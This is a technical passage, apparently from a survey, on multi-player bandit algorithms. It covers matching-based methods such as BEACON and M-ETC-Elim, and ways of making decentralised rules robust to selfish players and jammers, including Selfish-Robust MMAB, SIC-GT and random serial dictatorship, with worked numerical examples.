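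| player 1 with arm 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| player 2 with arm 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The leader rejects the pair in the last row first, although arm 3 is player 2's favourite. The sixth matching, with a total of 0.6, is not the best matching for any pair, so the players never need to try it.

At T = 100,000, assuming accurate estimates, the test in the proof needs about 16,000 rounds per matching to reject the second-best matching, and the players lose about 20,500 units by exploring. For their simulations, Boursier and colleagues used a tighter test that also counts samples from earlier epochs. With that test, the same calculation gives a loss of about 3,300 units, the same as if the players had known Δ.

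If the best matching is unique, the regret is of order M³K log T/Δ. If several matchings tie for the best, the leader never rejects them, so the players keep exchanging messages until the end. There are about log T epochs, and the messages grow by a fraction of a digit per epoch, so the regret grows like log² T. Boursier and colleagues reduce this by lengthening the epochs to $2^{p^c}$ rounds per matching in epoch p, for a whole number c. This lowers the exponent of log T from 2 to 1 + 1/c, but the guarantee for c = 2 applies only when T is above $e^{1.5\times10^{24}}$, and they call this part of their contribution mostly theoretical. With c = 1, they also prove a bound of order $M^{3/2}\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for any set of means, the first worst-case bound for this setting that grows more slowly than T.

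In simulations over 100 runs, M-ETC-Elim had far lower regret than Game of Thrones on the three-player example. It also performed best at long horizons on a harder problem with five players, five arms and two best matchings. Selfish, in which each player runs UCB and ignores the others, was competitive on the harder problem but failed badly on the three-player example.

### BEACON: sending only what has changed

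M-ETC-Elim loses up to a factor of M more than a good controller, partly because it spends equal time on every matching it has not yet rejected. *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) instead adapts CUCB, a UCB rule for controllers who choose combinations of arms. In the paper's algorithm, BEACON, the leader computes a UCB index for every player-arm pair and picks the matching with the highest total index.

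Each change of matching requires messages, so the players keep the same matching for a while. If its least-tried pair has n samples, they keep it for the largest power of 2 rounds that is at most n. This keeps the number of changes of order log T. The leader also has less to send than in M-ETC-Elim. With 10 players and 20 arms, M-ETC-Elim may need about 8,600 rounds per epoch to send every follower its arms in all remaining matchings. BEACON's leader sends each follower one arm, which takes 45 rounds in total, plus short signals.

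Followers would still send too much if they sent every digit of their estimates. After n samples, an average is typically off by about $1/\sqrt n$, and sending it to that precision takes a number of digits proportional to log n. In BEACON, a follower reports on an arm only when the number of samples it has taken from that arm has reached the next power of 2. As in SynCD, it sends only the change since its last report, without leading zeros.

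For example, a follower with 4,096 samples rounds its average to seven binary digits, a precision of 1/128. With rewards of 0 or 1, the average has typically moved by at most about 1/128 since the report at 2,048 samples. The change is then one unit in the last place, so the follower can send the change in one or two digits instead of sending all seven. The expected message length stays bounded however many samples the follower has. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Bandits with Parsimonious Hints* (2025) reuses this method, but every player receives all the estimates and computes the matching itself. This works only if all players compute the same matching, which the paper assumes.

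BEACON's regret is of order M²K log T/Δ, up to logarithms of K, even if several matchings tie for the best. No controller can improve on M²K log T/Δ in general if rewards may be correlated between pairs. In the worst case over all means, BEACON's regret is of order $M\sqrt{KT\log T}$, compared with $M\sqrt{KT}$ for the best controller. If rewards are independent, controllers can do better, and Boursier and Perchet cite a bound of order log²(M)·MK log T/Δ, which is lower than the bound proved for BEACON.

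| Algorithm | Must know in advance | Regret with one best matching | Regret with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Thrones (Bistritz and Leshem) | a small enough ε, which depends on the means | order $\log^{1+\delta}T$ | no guarantee |
| M-ETC-Elim (Boursier and colleagues) | T | M³K log T/Δ | MK(M² log T/Δ)$^{1+1/c}$ |
| BEACON (Shi and colleagues) | nothing beyond K | M²K log T/Δ | the same |

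Shi and colleagues tested BEACON on the five-player problem with two best matchings. Its regret was close to that of CUCB with a real controller and about a seventh of M-ETC-Elim's. Over 100 random problems with five players, five arms and a million rounds, BEACON's regret averaged about a sixth of M-ETC-Elim's. The regret of Game of Thrones was more than 100 times larger than BEACON's, so they left it out of the plots. Five players on five arms is a small network. The leader must also solve a matching problem in every epoch, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may be too much for simple devices.

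BEACON also works for goals other than maximising the sum of the players' rewards. If the players want to maximise the reward of the worst-off player, the best matching in the two-player example changes, because the trade that raises the total from 0.1 to 1 leaves player 2 with nothing. BEACON's regret still grows like log T for this goal and for others in which no player's gain lowers the group's score.

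### Arms that prefer some players

In all these problems, a collision destroys the arm's reward for everyone. Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, study markets in which the arm instead chooses one of the players, as a freelancer chooses among job offers. Each arm ranks the players, and the highest-ranked player who chose it receives the reward while the others receive 0. The group then loses only what the rejected players could have earned elsewhere. The goal is no longer the matching with the highest total reward but a stable one, in which no player and arm would both rather have each other than their current partners. Each player's regret is measured against its arm in a stable matching, and it can depend on how fast the others learn. Suppose both arms prefer player 1, who likes arm 1 slightly better than arm 2, while player 2 strongly prefers arm 2.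 If player 1 cannot yet tell which arm is better and takes arm 2, player 2 loses much more than player 1. Liu and colleagues show that players who explore for a fixed time and then report their rankings to a central platform can keep regret of order log T, but they must know the smallest gap to set that time. Players who report UCB rankings in every round need not know the gap, but they may end up in a stable matching that is worse for them than another one. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) gives K log T/Δ² as the best earlier upper bound and a lower bound of order M log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ, where Δ is now a gap between a player's own means.

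## What one deviating player can gain or destroy

Every guarantee so far assumes that all players follow the common rule, but nobody enforces this in a network without a controller. A selfish player deviates to raise its own reward, while a jammer deviates to lower the rewards of others, even if it loses reward itself. Boursier and Perchet noted in 2020 that earlier work on robust algorithms had considered only jammers, and called selfish players the more natural case.

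Researchers test a rule against selfish players by checking whether it is an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single player can gain more than ε in expected total reward by deviating. If ε grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the possible gain per round approaches zero as T increases. In the running example, players who share the top three arms equally each earn 0.8 per round. A deviation that raises this to 0.9 gains 10,000 over 100,000 rounds. Because this gain grows in proportion to T, a rule that allows the deviation fails the test.

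### Ways to profit from a cooperative rule

In Rosenski and colleagues' algorithm, a selfish player can skip Musical Chairs and choose arm 1 in every round, so the others settle on arms 2 and 3. The selfish player then earns 0.9 per round and the others average 0.75. The three still earn 2.4 together, so the long-run collective regret is unchanged.

SIC-MMAB has the same weakness one step earlier. In the running example, a selfish player who keeps pulling arm 5 in the first draw of seats gets the highest rank and therefore arm 1.

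In DPE1, a selfish leader can announce arms 2, 3 and 4 as the top three and keep arm 1 for itself. The two followers then take turns on the announced arms and each earn (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63 per round. The leader gains 10,000 units over 100,000 rounds, and each follower loses about 16,700. The followers don't explore, so they are unlikely to notice.

Pooling everyone's results, as SIC-MMAB does, makes lying harder but not impossible. A selfish player can report that arm 1 never gave a reward and that arm 4 always did. The two honest players' results still count, so the pooled averages of both arms tie at 0.6. The selfish player can also tamper with the messages between the other two, because a player who notices a collision doesn't learn who caused it. It turns a 0 into a 1 by pulling the receiver's arm. It can raise the honest totals for arm 4 almost to the maximum, which lifts that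 arm's average to 0.8, and the others eventually reject arm 1.

Some rules let a player keep the first good arm that it finds free, so a player can gain by deciding early. Suppose that the players draw arms at random until they can tell arm 1 from arm 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a player who accepts an error chance of 1/T needs about 1,150 collision-free samples of each arm, or 9,000 rounds. A player who accepts an error chance of 1% needs 460 samples, or 3,600 rounds, and takes arm 1 long before the others are ready. Being first gains this player up to 10,000 units, while the extra risk of ending up on arm 2 loses it about 100 units on average.

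A player can also make the others miscount the players. Under statistic sensing, players notice a collision only when the arm's draw is nonzero, so they notice more of the collisions on good arms. If a selfish player stays on arm 1 while the other two choose arms at random, those two record a collision in 44% of the rounds in which their arm's draw is nonzero. They then estimate M as 3.6 and round it to 4. They take turns on four arms and earn 0.7 each, while the selfish player earns 0.825 or more by always taking the best arm they leave free. Boursier and Perchet prevent this by estimating the collision rate separately for each arm before averaging.

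### Why the two defences conflict

A selfish player can also pose as a jammer. Suppose the three players take turns on arms 1, 2 and 3, and one of them starts choosing arm 1 in every round. The outcome depends on how the other two respond.

| Response of the other two | The deviator earns | Each other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| keep taking turns on arms 1, 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| leave arm 1 and take turns on arms 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

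If the deviator is a jammer, the other players should leave, because each of them loses another 0.25 per round by staying and a jammer doesn't mind earning only 0.3. They should stay if the deviator is selfish, because it then loses 0.5 per round and has no reason to deviate, whereas it would earn 0.9 instead of 0.8 if they left. The others observe the same collisions in both cases, so they can't tell which kind of deviator they face.

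Boursier and Perchet conclude that a rule cannot withstand both jammers and selfish players, because it would have to give up a jammed arm to withstand jammers but keep using that arm to withstand selfish players. A jammer can also exploit rules that punish deviators by triggering the punishment on purpose, which lowers everyone's reward for the rest of the game.

### Without sensing, a squatter looks like a bad arm

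Boursier and Perchet prove that without sensing, no rule can both have regret sublinear in T on every problem and be an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε sublinear in T. The argument compares two situations on the running example.

1. In the first, there are three players, and one of them chooses arm 1 in every round.
2. In the second, there are only two players, both honest, and arm 1 has mean 0. The other arms are the same.
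3. An honest player sees only its own rewards. In both situations it always receives 0 from arm 1, and its other observations have the same distribution. The honest players therefore behave the same way in both.
4. In the second situation, each visit to arm 1 loses at least 0.7, the mean of the second-best arm there. Players with sublinear regret must therefore visit arm 1 in only a vanishing share of the rounds.
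5. By step 3, they also stay away from arm 1 in the first situation, so the selfish player earns almost 0.9 per round.
6. If all three had followed the rule, they would have earned at most 2.4 per round together, so at least one of them would have earned at most 0.8. That player gains about 0.1 per round or more by deviating.

Step 3 requires that the players do not know M and that an arm may have mean 0. Two honest players who knew that there were three could become suspicious if they never met the third on arms 2, 3 and 4. Some no-sensing algorithms assume a known positive lower bound on all the means, which could let the players recognise an arm that always gives reward 0 as occupied.

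The selfish player must also know from the start that arm 1 is the best. The definition of a Nash equilibrium allows this because it covers every possible strategy, including one that happens to play arm 1 in every round. Boursier and Perchet add that the player doesn't need this knowledge if the best arm is K times better than the second-best. The player can then pick an arm at random and stay on it, with a 1/K chance that it is the best one.

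Committing to a random arm can help a player only if the rule treats players unequally. Suppose one arm has mean 0.9 and the other four have mean 0.1. A player whom the rule always puts on a poor arm earns 0.1 per round, but would earn 0.26 on average by committing to a random arm. If three players share the top three arms equally, each expects 0.37. An equal share is the average of the top M means, which is never lower than the average of all K means, so a random commitment can't beat it. In the running example, a random commitment would earn 0.6 instead of 0.8.

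An ordinary learner has to find the best arm before it can occupy it. While it explores, the others also receive rewards from arm 1, and when these rewards stop, they have evidence that someone is occupying it. Boursier and Perchet leave open whether a rule without sensing could withstand selfish players who are limited to reasonable strategies of this kind.

### With different means, players gain by misreporting

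If the means differ between players, players cannot check each other's values, even with full sensing. Boursier and Perchet prove that in this setting no rule can both achieve sublinear regret against the best matching and keep a selfish player's gain sublinear.

In Bistritz and Leshem's three-player example, the best matching gives player 3 arm 1, where it earns 0.4 per round, although it would earn 0.8 on arm 3. Suppose player 3 behaves as if arm 3 always gave it a reward of 1 and the other arms always gave it 0. Under these false values, the best matching that puts player 3 on arm 3 totals 1.35, and the best matching that doesn't totals 1.15, so player 3 gets arm 3 and earns 0.8 instead of 0.4. Player 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the group's actual total falls from 1.55 to 1.15.

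The harm can be much larger than the gain. If player 2 tells the same lie instead, it moves from arm 2 to arm 3 and gains 0.05 per round. Player 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.05, and the group's total falls to 0.75.

The general proof has the same structure.

1. Choose a problem in which the selfish player's favourite arm has mean 1/2, and the best matching beats every matching that gives the player this arm by at least 1/3, with equality for the best of them.
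2. If the player is honest, sublinear regret means that it holds its favourite arm in only a vanishing share of the rounds.
3. The player instead behaves as if its favourite arm always paid 1 and all others paid 0. This adds 1/2 to the total of every matching that gives it that arm, and adds nothing to any other matching. Since 1/2 is more than 1/3, the best matching now gives the player its favourite arm.
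4. The other players observe exactly what they would if the false values were true. The rule must have sublinear regret in that case too, so the player gets its favourite arm in almost every round.
5. Its gain per round is at least the difference between its best and second-best means, and the total gain grows in proportion to T.

Here the selfish player doesn't have to know all the means in advance. It only needs to know its own favourite arm, and in algorithms such as M-ETC-Elim it could explore honestly and then falsify the numbers it sends. But if another player has a stronger claim to that arm, the liar may receive its worst arm, because it has reported that every arm except its favourite is equally worthless.

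Players who want to withstand selfish behaviour must aim for less than the best matching. Boursier and Perchet trace this limit to a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou on assigning items to three or more people by lottery. The theorem shows that no method can be symmetric, Pareto optimal and strategyproof at once. Symmetric means that people with the same values expect the same reward. Pareto optimal means that no alternative makes one person better off without hurting another, and strategyproof means that honesty is always a person's best choice.

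### Jammers who attack at random

Making deviation unprofitable does not stop a jammer, because a jammer accepts losses. Nothing stops a jammer that can predict the other players well enough. Bubeck and colleagues forced linear regret on two players with an opponent that blocks at most one arm per round, so a single jammer could do the same on arms that always give a reward, if it knew the players' rules and everything they had observed. Guarantees against jammers therefore restrict how the jammers attack, or allow the regret to grow with the number of attacks.

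In *Learning to Coordinate in a Decentralized Cognitive Radio Network in Presence of Jammers*, Sawant, Kumar and colleagues (2018) limit the attack to J jammers, fewer than the M honest players, that block J arms chosen at random from the top M in each round. Sawant and colleagues consider this the worst attack, because players can avoid a fixed target. Suppose one jammer joins three honest players in the running example. If it always blocks arm 1, the players can move to arms 2, 3 and 4 and lose 0.5 per round. If it blocks arm 1, 2 or 3 at random, the players who take turns on those arms together lose a third of their reward, or 0.8 per round.

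The players can also take turns on more than M arms, since the additional arms have lower means but are safe from jamming. With one jammer, each player earns 0.53 per round on the top three arms and 0.50 on the top four, so three arms are better. With two jammers, each earns 0.27 on three arms and 0.30 on four, so four are better. The players therefore need to estimate the number of jammers J as well as M and the means.

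Players cannot work out both the number of players and the number of jammers from the collision rate alone. If everyone draws from all five arms at random, a player collides in 48.8% of rounds both with three players and one jammer and with four players and no jammer. Sawant and colleagues give two solutions.

- In their CDJ algorithm, players can tell who caused a collision. For example, the receiver normally reports a failed transmission, but a jammer also blocks that report.
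- In CNJ, players cannot tell. After exploring at random, they settle on different arms and move through all K arms in turn. Any further collision must come from a jammer. If a player still collides in 20% of the rounds on five arms, there is one jammer, and the earlier rate of 48.8% then gives M = 3.

A third algorithm, CUJ, covers jammers who cannot coordinate and may block the same arm. With probability 1 − δ, the regret of each of the three algorithms is at most a constant that does not depend on T. Regret here is measured against the most the players could earn while the jammers attack. The constant is large. For CDJ on the running example with one jammer and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 43,000 rounds of random exploration, which lose about 29,000 units.

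Sawant and colleagues used much shorter learning phases in their simulations, about 13,000 rounds out of 30,000. Their algorithms' regret then stopped growing, while that of RhoRand and Musical Chairs kept growing. The estimates of J depend on jammers attacking at random while the players are learning, so jammers who stay quiet until the learning ends would go uncounted. Boursier and Perchet explain in their survey that researchers restrict jammers in this way because unrestricted ones could adapt to the players and cause enormous losses.

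### Regret that grows with the number of attacks

A few attacks can do lasting damage to rules that use collisions as messages. In DPE1, a follower treats an unexpected collision as the start of a message from the leader. A jammer who imitates one nine-round message could make a follower replace arm 3 with arm 4 on its list. If nobody corrects the list, the group loses 0.3 units in every third round, or about 10,000 units over 100,000 rounds.

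*Attacking Multi-Player Bandits and How to Robustify Them* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who collide with the honest players on purpose and may use any algorithm. The regret of the honest players' algorithm, RESYNC, grows at most in proportion to the number of collisions the attackers cause, up to logarithmic factors. The players don't need to know this number or the attackers' algorithm. The first version of the paper was titled *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* (2022).

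Mahesh and colleagues also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to C, so RESYNC's dependence on C is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, 1,000 collisions on the top three arms directly destroy 700 to 900 units. RESYNC keeps these collisions from causing a loss that grows with T, as they do in the DPE1 example. An attacker who causes a collision in every round can still force regret proportional to T.

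Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks*, extend the idea to players with different means. Attackers may block any number of arms, but every arm must have a positive chance of being free in each round. The Game of Thrones algorithm fails under such attacks, because attacking about log T rounds during the search phases is enough to make the players choose a wrong matching, which they then use for a whole exploitation phase. In the three-player example, the second-best matching loses 0.35 per round, and the last exploitation phase takes about half of the game. At T = 100,000, choosing that matching for the last phase could lose about 17,500 units.

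Magesh and Veeravalli give the players a limited number of rounds in which they can send each other one bit that no attacker can alter. The players explore in a fixed order without colliding, so they treat every reward of 0 as an attack and discard it. This works only if the arms never give a reward of 0 by themselves. During the search for the best matching, a settled player ignores a 0 on its own arm and learns from the bits whether anyone is still searching.

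The regret is of order $\log^{1+\delta}T + W$, where W is the number of rounds in which the attackers block at least one arm. Unlike C, which includes only actual collisions, W also includes attacks on arms that nobody is using. The protected bits are a strong assumption, since a channel that attackers cannot reach lets players avoid much of the problem.

Gan's strategy for players without sensing needs no protected channel, and its guarantee also covers jammers who fix their attacks before the game. To the players, a blocked arm is the same as an arm whose reward the opponent has set to 0, so the √T bound holds for any number of attacks. But Gan compares the players with the best fixed set of arms given the attacks, while Magesh and Veeravalli compare them with what they would earn if nobody attacked. If a jammer blocks arm 1 throughout the running example, Gan's benchmark is 1.9 per round,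 and theirs is still 2.4.

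## Rules that make deviation unprofitable

The impossibility proofs cover players without sensing and players whose means differ arbitrarily. Boursier and Perchet show that a deviator's gain can be kept to order log T if each arm has the same mean for all players and the players can see the arms' underlying rewards. Under their first rule, for statistic sensing, players ignore collisions after a few preparatory steps. Under their second, for full sensing, players can exchange messages and punish anyone who interferes.

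### What a deviator may gain and what it must pay

Let s be the rules that all players follow, and let $\mathrm{Rew}^j(s)$ be player j's total reward over T rounds. If player j switches to another rule s′ while the others keep to theirs, the combination is $(s', s_{-j})$. The rules form an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every player j and every s′,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rew}^j(s',s_{-j})]\le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rew}^j(s)]+\varepsilon .$$

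This limits what a deviator can gain, but it allows a player to ruin the others at no cost to itself. Boursier and Perchet therefore add a second test. The rules are (α, ε)-stable if, for all players i and j, every s′ and every loss ℓ ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rew}^i(s',s_{-j})]<\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rew}^i(s)]-\ell\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rew}^j(s',s_{-j})]<\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rew}^j(s)]+\varepsilon-\alpha\ell .$$

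A deviator who makes another player lose ℓ must then lose about αℓ itself. With α = 0.5, making another player lose 10,000 units of reward means losing 5,000 units, to within ε. With α = 0, this test adds nothing to the first one.

### Equal shares by rotation

A rule can treat all players equally on average and still reward cheating. For example, if three players are randomly assigned to arms 1, 2 and 3 and keep them, a player who rigs the assignment gets the best arm, arm 1, permanently.

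If the players take turns on the three arms after the draw, the player who starts on arm 1 is never more than 0.1 units ahead of an equal share. Players then gain little by rigging the draw and have no reason to hurry through exploration to claim the best arm. In their survey, Boursier and Perchet distinguish two kinds of fairness, one in which players have equal expected rewards before the draw and one in which they earn equal rewards in the long run whatever the draw.

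Rotation removes only the reward for getting a good rank. A deviator can still lie about the arms, alter other players' messages or make the others miscount the players.

### Selfish-Robust MMAB

The rule for statistic sensing uses no messages. It runs as follows.

1. Each player draws from all K arms at random until it has checked for a collision $39^2K^2\log T$ times on every arm. It can check only when the arm's underlying reward is positive. It computes a collision rate for each arm, averages the K rates and converts the result into M.
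2. It keeps drawing at random for another 15% of that time, because the players finish counting at different moments.
3. It draws from the first M arms until it receives a positive reward. That arm's number becomes its rank, and it waits on the arm until the others have ranks too.
4. It follows Alternate Exploration, in which players take turns on their own lists of the best arms, until round T.

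A single deviator cannot change the count. Suppose it chooses arm k with probability $q_k$ while the other M − 1 players draw at random. An honest player on arm k avoids a collision with probability $(1-1/K)^{M-2}(1-q_k)$. The $q_k$ add up to 1, so the average over the arms is

$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{M-2}\left(1-\frac1K\sum_k q_k\right)=\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{M-1},$$

the same as if the deviator drew at random too. In the running example, a deviator who stays on arm 1 raises the collision rate there to 100% and lowers it to 20% on the other four arms. The average is 36%, which gives the correct M = 3.

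A deviating player cannot keep another player from getting a rank, because the M − 1 players other than the one seeking a rank always leave at least one of the M arms free. The deviating player can choose its own rank, but with rotation this gains it almost nothing.

In step 4, the honest players' choices depend only on the arms' underlying rewards, which a deviator cannot alter. Once their lists are correct, the deviator does best by taking the best arm they leave free, which is the arm the rule would have given it anyway. When an honest player leaves arm 3 to explore, the deviator is due to play arm 1 or 2, so it gains nothing by switching to arm 3. It can gain only by skipping its own exploration and by taking advantage of the start of the game and the rare rounds in which some player's list is wrong.

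Boursier and Perchet prove that the regret is at most M times the centralised bound plus a term of order $MK^3\log T/\mu_{(K)}$, where $\mu_{(K)}$ is the lowest mean. A deviator gains at most the centralised bound (2.50 log T on the running example) plus a term of order $K^3\log T\cdot\mu_{(1)}/\mu_{(K)}$. This holds even if the deviator knows all the means from the start.

The rule is also stable with $\alpha=\mu_{(M)}/\mu_{(1)}$, which is 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 here. A deviator can do lasting harm only by colliding with another player. In each collision, the victim loses at most 0.9, and the deviator gives up at least the 0.7 it could have earned on a free arm. To reduce another player's reward by 9,000, the deviator must therefore give up about 7,000 of its own.

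The robust count is extremely slow. At T = 100,000, each player needs about 438,000 checks per arm. A player visits arm 5 in one round out of five, and the arm gives a reward in one visit out of five, so the count would take about 11 million rounds. It cannot finish in any game shorter than about 16 million rounds. The constant 39² comes from the proof. A shorter count might work in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

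Ignoring collisions also helps when colliding players share an arm's reward instead of losing it. *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) uses the same argument for its equilibrium.

### Messages that reveal tampering

Players with full sensing can pool their samples and avoid the factor M. In SIC-MMAB, they send their results to each other through forced collisions. SIC-GT adapts this algorithm to withstand a selfish player. GT stands for "Grim Trigger", the game-theory strategy of cooperating until the first deviation and punishing forever after.

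The players first draw arms at random for $12eK^2\log T$ rounds to estimate how many players there are. They see every collision, so they can estimate this from the overall collision rate. A deviator can't change an honest player's collision rate by choosing a particular arm, because an honest player drawing at random hits any given arm with probability 1/K. The players then get ranks as before, and the players ranked 1 and 2 become leaders. After each exploration phase, every player sends its average reward for each arm to both leaders.

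As in SIC-MMAB, a third player can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0, because it cannot undo a collision. The receiver therefore sends every message back. Suppose player 3 sends 101 to leader 1, and player 2 interferes with the second digit. Leader 1 receives 111 and sends it back. Player 2 cannot change the second digit back to 0, so player 3 sees that the message was altered.

| Step | First digit | Second digit | Third digit |
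|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 sends | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leader 1 reads | 1 | 1 (altered) | 1 |
| Leader 1 sends back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 3 reads | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 3 compares 111 with the 101 it sent and knows that someone interfered. Player 2 could hide this only by changing the second returned digit back to 0.

The protocol needs other defences against players who follow the transmission rules but send false numbers. A player could send the two leaders different numbers, so the leaders exchange and compare all the numbers they have received. A leader could announce a false list of good arms, so both leaders announce their lists and the other players check that they match. With n + 1 leaders, the same protocol withstands n selfish players if M is known.

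A player could also send both leaders the same false report. For each arm, the leaders discard the highest and lowest reports and average the other M − 2, which keeps the result within the range of the honest reports. This requires at least three players, and with exactly three, only the middle report remains. If the honest players report 0.88 and 0.91 for arm 1, a selfish player who reports 0 moves the result to 0.88, and one who reports 1 moves it to 0.91.

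Up to constant factors, the regret bound is the sum of three terms. Exploration adds $\log T/d_k$ for each arm outside the top M, where $d_k$ is again the M-th best mean minus the k-th best, which has the same form as the centralised bound. The initial count adds $K^2M\log T$. The messages add $KM^2\log^2(\log T/\Delta^2)$, where Δ is the gap. This term has a factor of M² instead of the M³ in SIC-MMAB because the reports go only to the leaders.

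The constants are much worse than SIC-MMAB's. In the running example at T = 100,000, the initial count takes 9,400 rounds and loses 11,700 units of reward. The middle report contains only one player's samples, so each player needs about 8,200 samples of arms 3 and 4 to tell them apart with the margins in the proof. Exploration then loses about 16,600 units, and the messages lose about 5,000. The total loss is about 33,000 units, or 14% of the ideal reward, compared with 1,430 for SIC-MMAB.

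### Punishing a player whom nobody can identify

An honest player who detects interference knows that someone deviated, but not who. The punishment must therefore make every possible deviator worse off than an equal share, whichever arm it goes to. Let $\bar\mu_M$ be the average of the top M means, which is the equal share. If each of the M − 1 punishers chooses arm k with probability $p_k$, a deviator on arm k earns

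$$\mu_k(1-p_k)^{M-1}.$$

The punishers set this equal to $\gamma\bar\mu_M$ for some γ below 1, which gives

$$p_k=1-\left(\frac{\gamma\,\bar\mu_M}{\mu_k}\right)^{\frac1{M-1}},\qquad \gamma=\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{M-1}.$$

An arm whose mean is below $\gamma\bar\mu_M$ needs no punishers, so they play it with probability 0. In the running example, γ is 0.8² = 0.64 and the equal share is 0.8, so the target is 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512.

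| Arm | Mean | Probability for each punisher | Deviator earns there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

With these probabilities, which add up to 0.59, the deviator earns at most 0.512 per round instead of 0.8. SIC-GT scales them up to a total of 1, which gives 0.42, 0.34 and 0.25. The deviator then does best on arm 4, where it earns 0.4 per round.

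This works only if the $p_k$ never add up to more than 1, and that determines γ. If all arms have the same mean, the punishers cannot do better than draw uniformly, and the deviator keeps a share $(1-1/K)^{M-1}$, so no smaller γ works in general. To see that this γ is always enough, let S be the set of arms with $p_k>0$ and $\mu_S$ their average mean. By convexity,

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\le |S|\left(1-\left(\frac{\gamma\bar\mu_M}{\mu_S}\right)^{\frac1{M-1}}\right).$$

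If S has at least M arms, it contains the top M, so $\mu_S\le\bar\mu_M$ and the right side is at most $|S|/K\le 1$. If S is smaller, then $|S|\mu_S\le M\bar\mu_M$, and the sum is at most 1 if $x(1-x)^{M-1}\le\gamma/M$ for $x=1/|S|$. The left side is largest at $x=1/M$, where it is $(1-1/M)^{M-1}/M$. This is at most $\gamma/M$ because $M\le K$.

Drawing all arms uniformly would be a simpler punishment, but it can leave deviation profitable. Suppose three players share five arms, and the top three arms have means 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so each player earns 0.5 per round on average by cooperating. If the other two players punish uniformly, a deviator who stays on arm 1 earns 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576. With the probabilities above, each punisher chooses arm 1 with probability 0.40 and the deviator earns at most 0.32.

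The punishers need the arms' mean rewards to calculate these probabilities, and their earlier estimates may be too rough. They therefore start by estimating every mean, to within about 12% in the running example. This requires full sensing, which lets them see an arm's underlying reward even when the deviator collides with them. Allowing for the remaining errors, Boursier and Perchet prove that a deviator gets at most (1 + γ)/2 of the equal share, or 0.656 per round in the example.

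But the estimation can take too long. With SIC-GT's stopping rule and T = 100,000, each punisher needs about 16,000 samples of arm 5, which takes about 81,000 rounds because it visits the arms in turn. Meanwhile the deviator can pull the best arm that the two punishers leave free and earn about 0.85 per round, more than its equal share. The threat of punishment therefore doesn't deter deviation at this horizon. The estimation time grows only like log T, so at 10 million rounds it is about 1% of the game and the threat is effective.

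With enough rounds, SIC-GT is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order log T, up to factors that depend on K, M and the means. It is less stable than Selfish-Robust MMAB, with α = (1 − γ)/2 = 0.18 here. Under this bound, the honest players can lose everything during the punishment, while the deviator is only guaranteed to lose 18% of its share.

### When the players' means differ

If the arms' mean rewards differ between players, no rule can reach the best matching and also ensure that players don't gain by lying. Boursier and Perchet instead target the outcome of random serial dictatorship, which gives players no reason to lie. It puts the players in a random order. The first takes its favourite arm, the second takes its favourite among the rest, and so on.

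A player's report does not affect its place in the order or the choices of the players before it. An honest report gives it the best arm still free at its turn, so lying cannot get it a better one. The method needs only each player's ranking of the arms, not the mean rewards.

These rules lower the total reward. In Bistritz and Leshem's three-player example, the best matching earns 1.55 per round, and the six possible orders give the following results.

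| Order of players | Arms of players 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.55 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.15 |

The average total is 1.125, or 73% of the best total. Player 3's expected reward is 0.5 per round. If player 3 claimed, as before, that arm 3 always gives a reward and the others never do, it would still get arm 3 only when it chooses before the other two players, and otherwise it might get arm 2 instead of arm 1.

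The loss can be much larger with more players. Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, assume normalised values and as many items as players. If the best total is U and there are M players, serial dictatorship earns at least U²/(eM), and no truthful method can guarantee more than U²/M. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014) shows that serial dictatorship's worst-case share of the best total shrinks like 1/√M, and that no truthful method does better as M grows.

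Mean rewards in a bandit problem need not be normalised, and without normalisation the share of the optimal total reward can fall to 1/M with M players. Suppose one of ten players earns 0.9 on arm 1 and nothing elsewhere, while the other nine earn almost nothing on any arm but like arm 1 best. The player who can earn 0.9 gets arm 1 only when it is first in the order, which happens one time in ten, so the average total drops from about 0.9 to about 0.09.

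Boursier and Perchet define RSD-regret as regret against the expected total reward of random serial dictatorship. In the three-player example, a rule with no RSD-regret still gets 0.425 less reward per round than the best matching. Their algorithm for this benchmark, RSD-GT, requires full sensing and starts the same way as SIC-GT.

- Each player explores the arms in turn until it knows its M best arms and their order.
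- It then sends this list to everyone by forced collisions. Each player repeats the list, so tampering shows.
- Players who have sent their lists calculate who gets which arm and use those arms. The order of choice rotates from block to block, first 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2.

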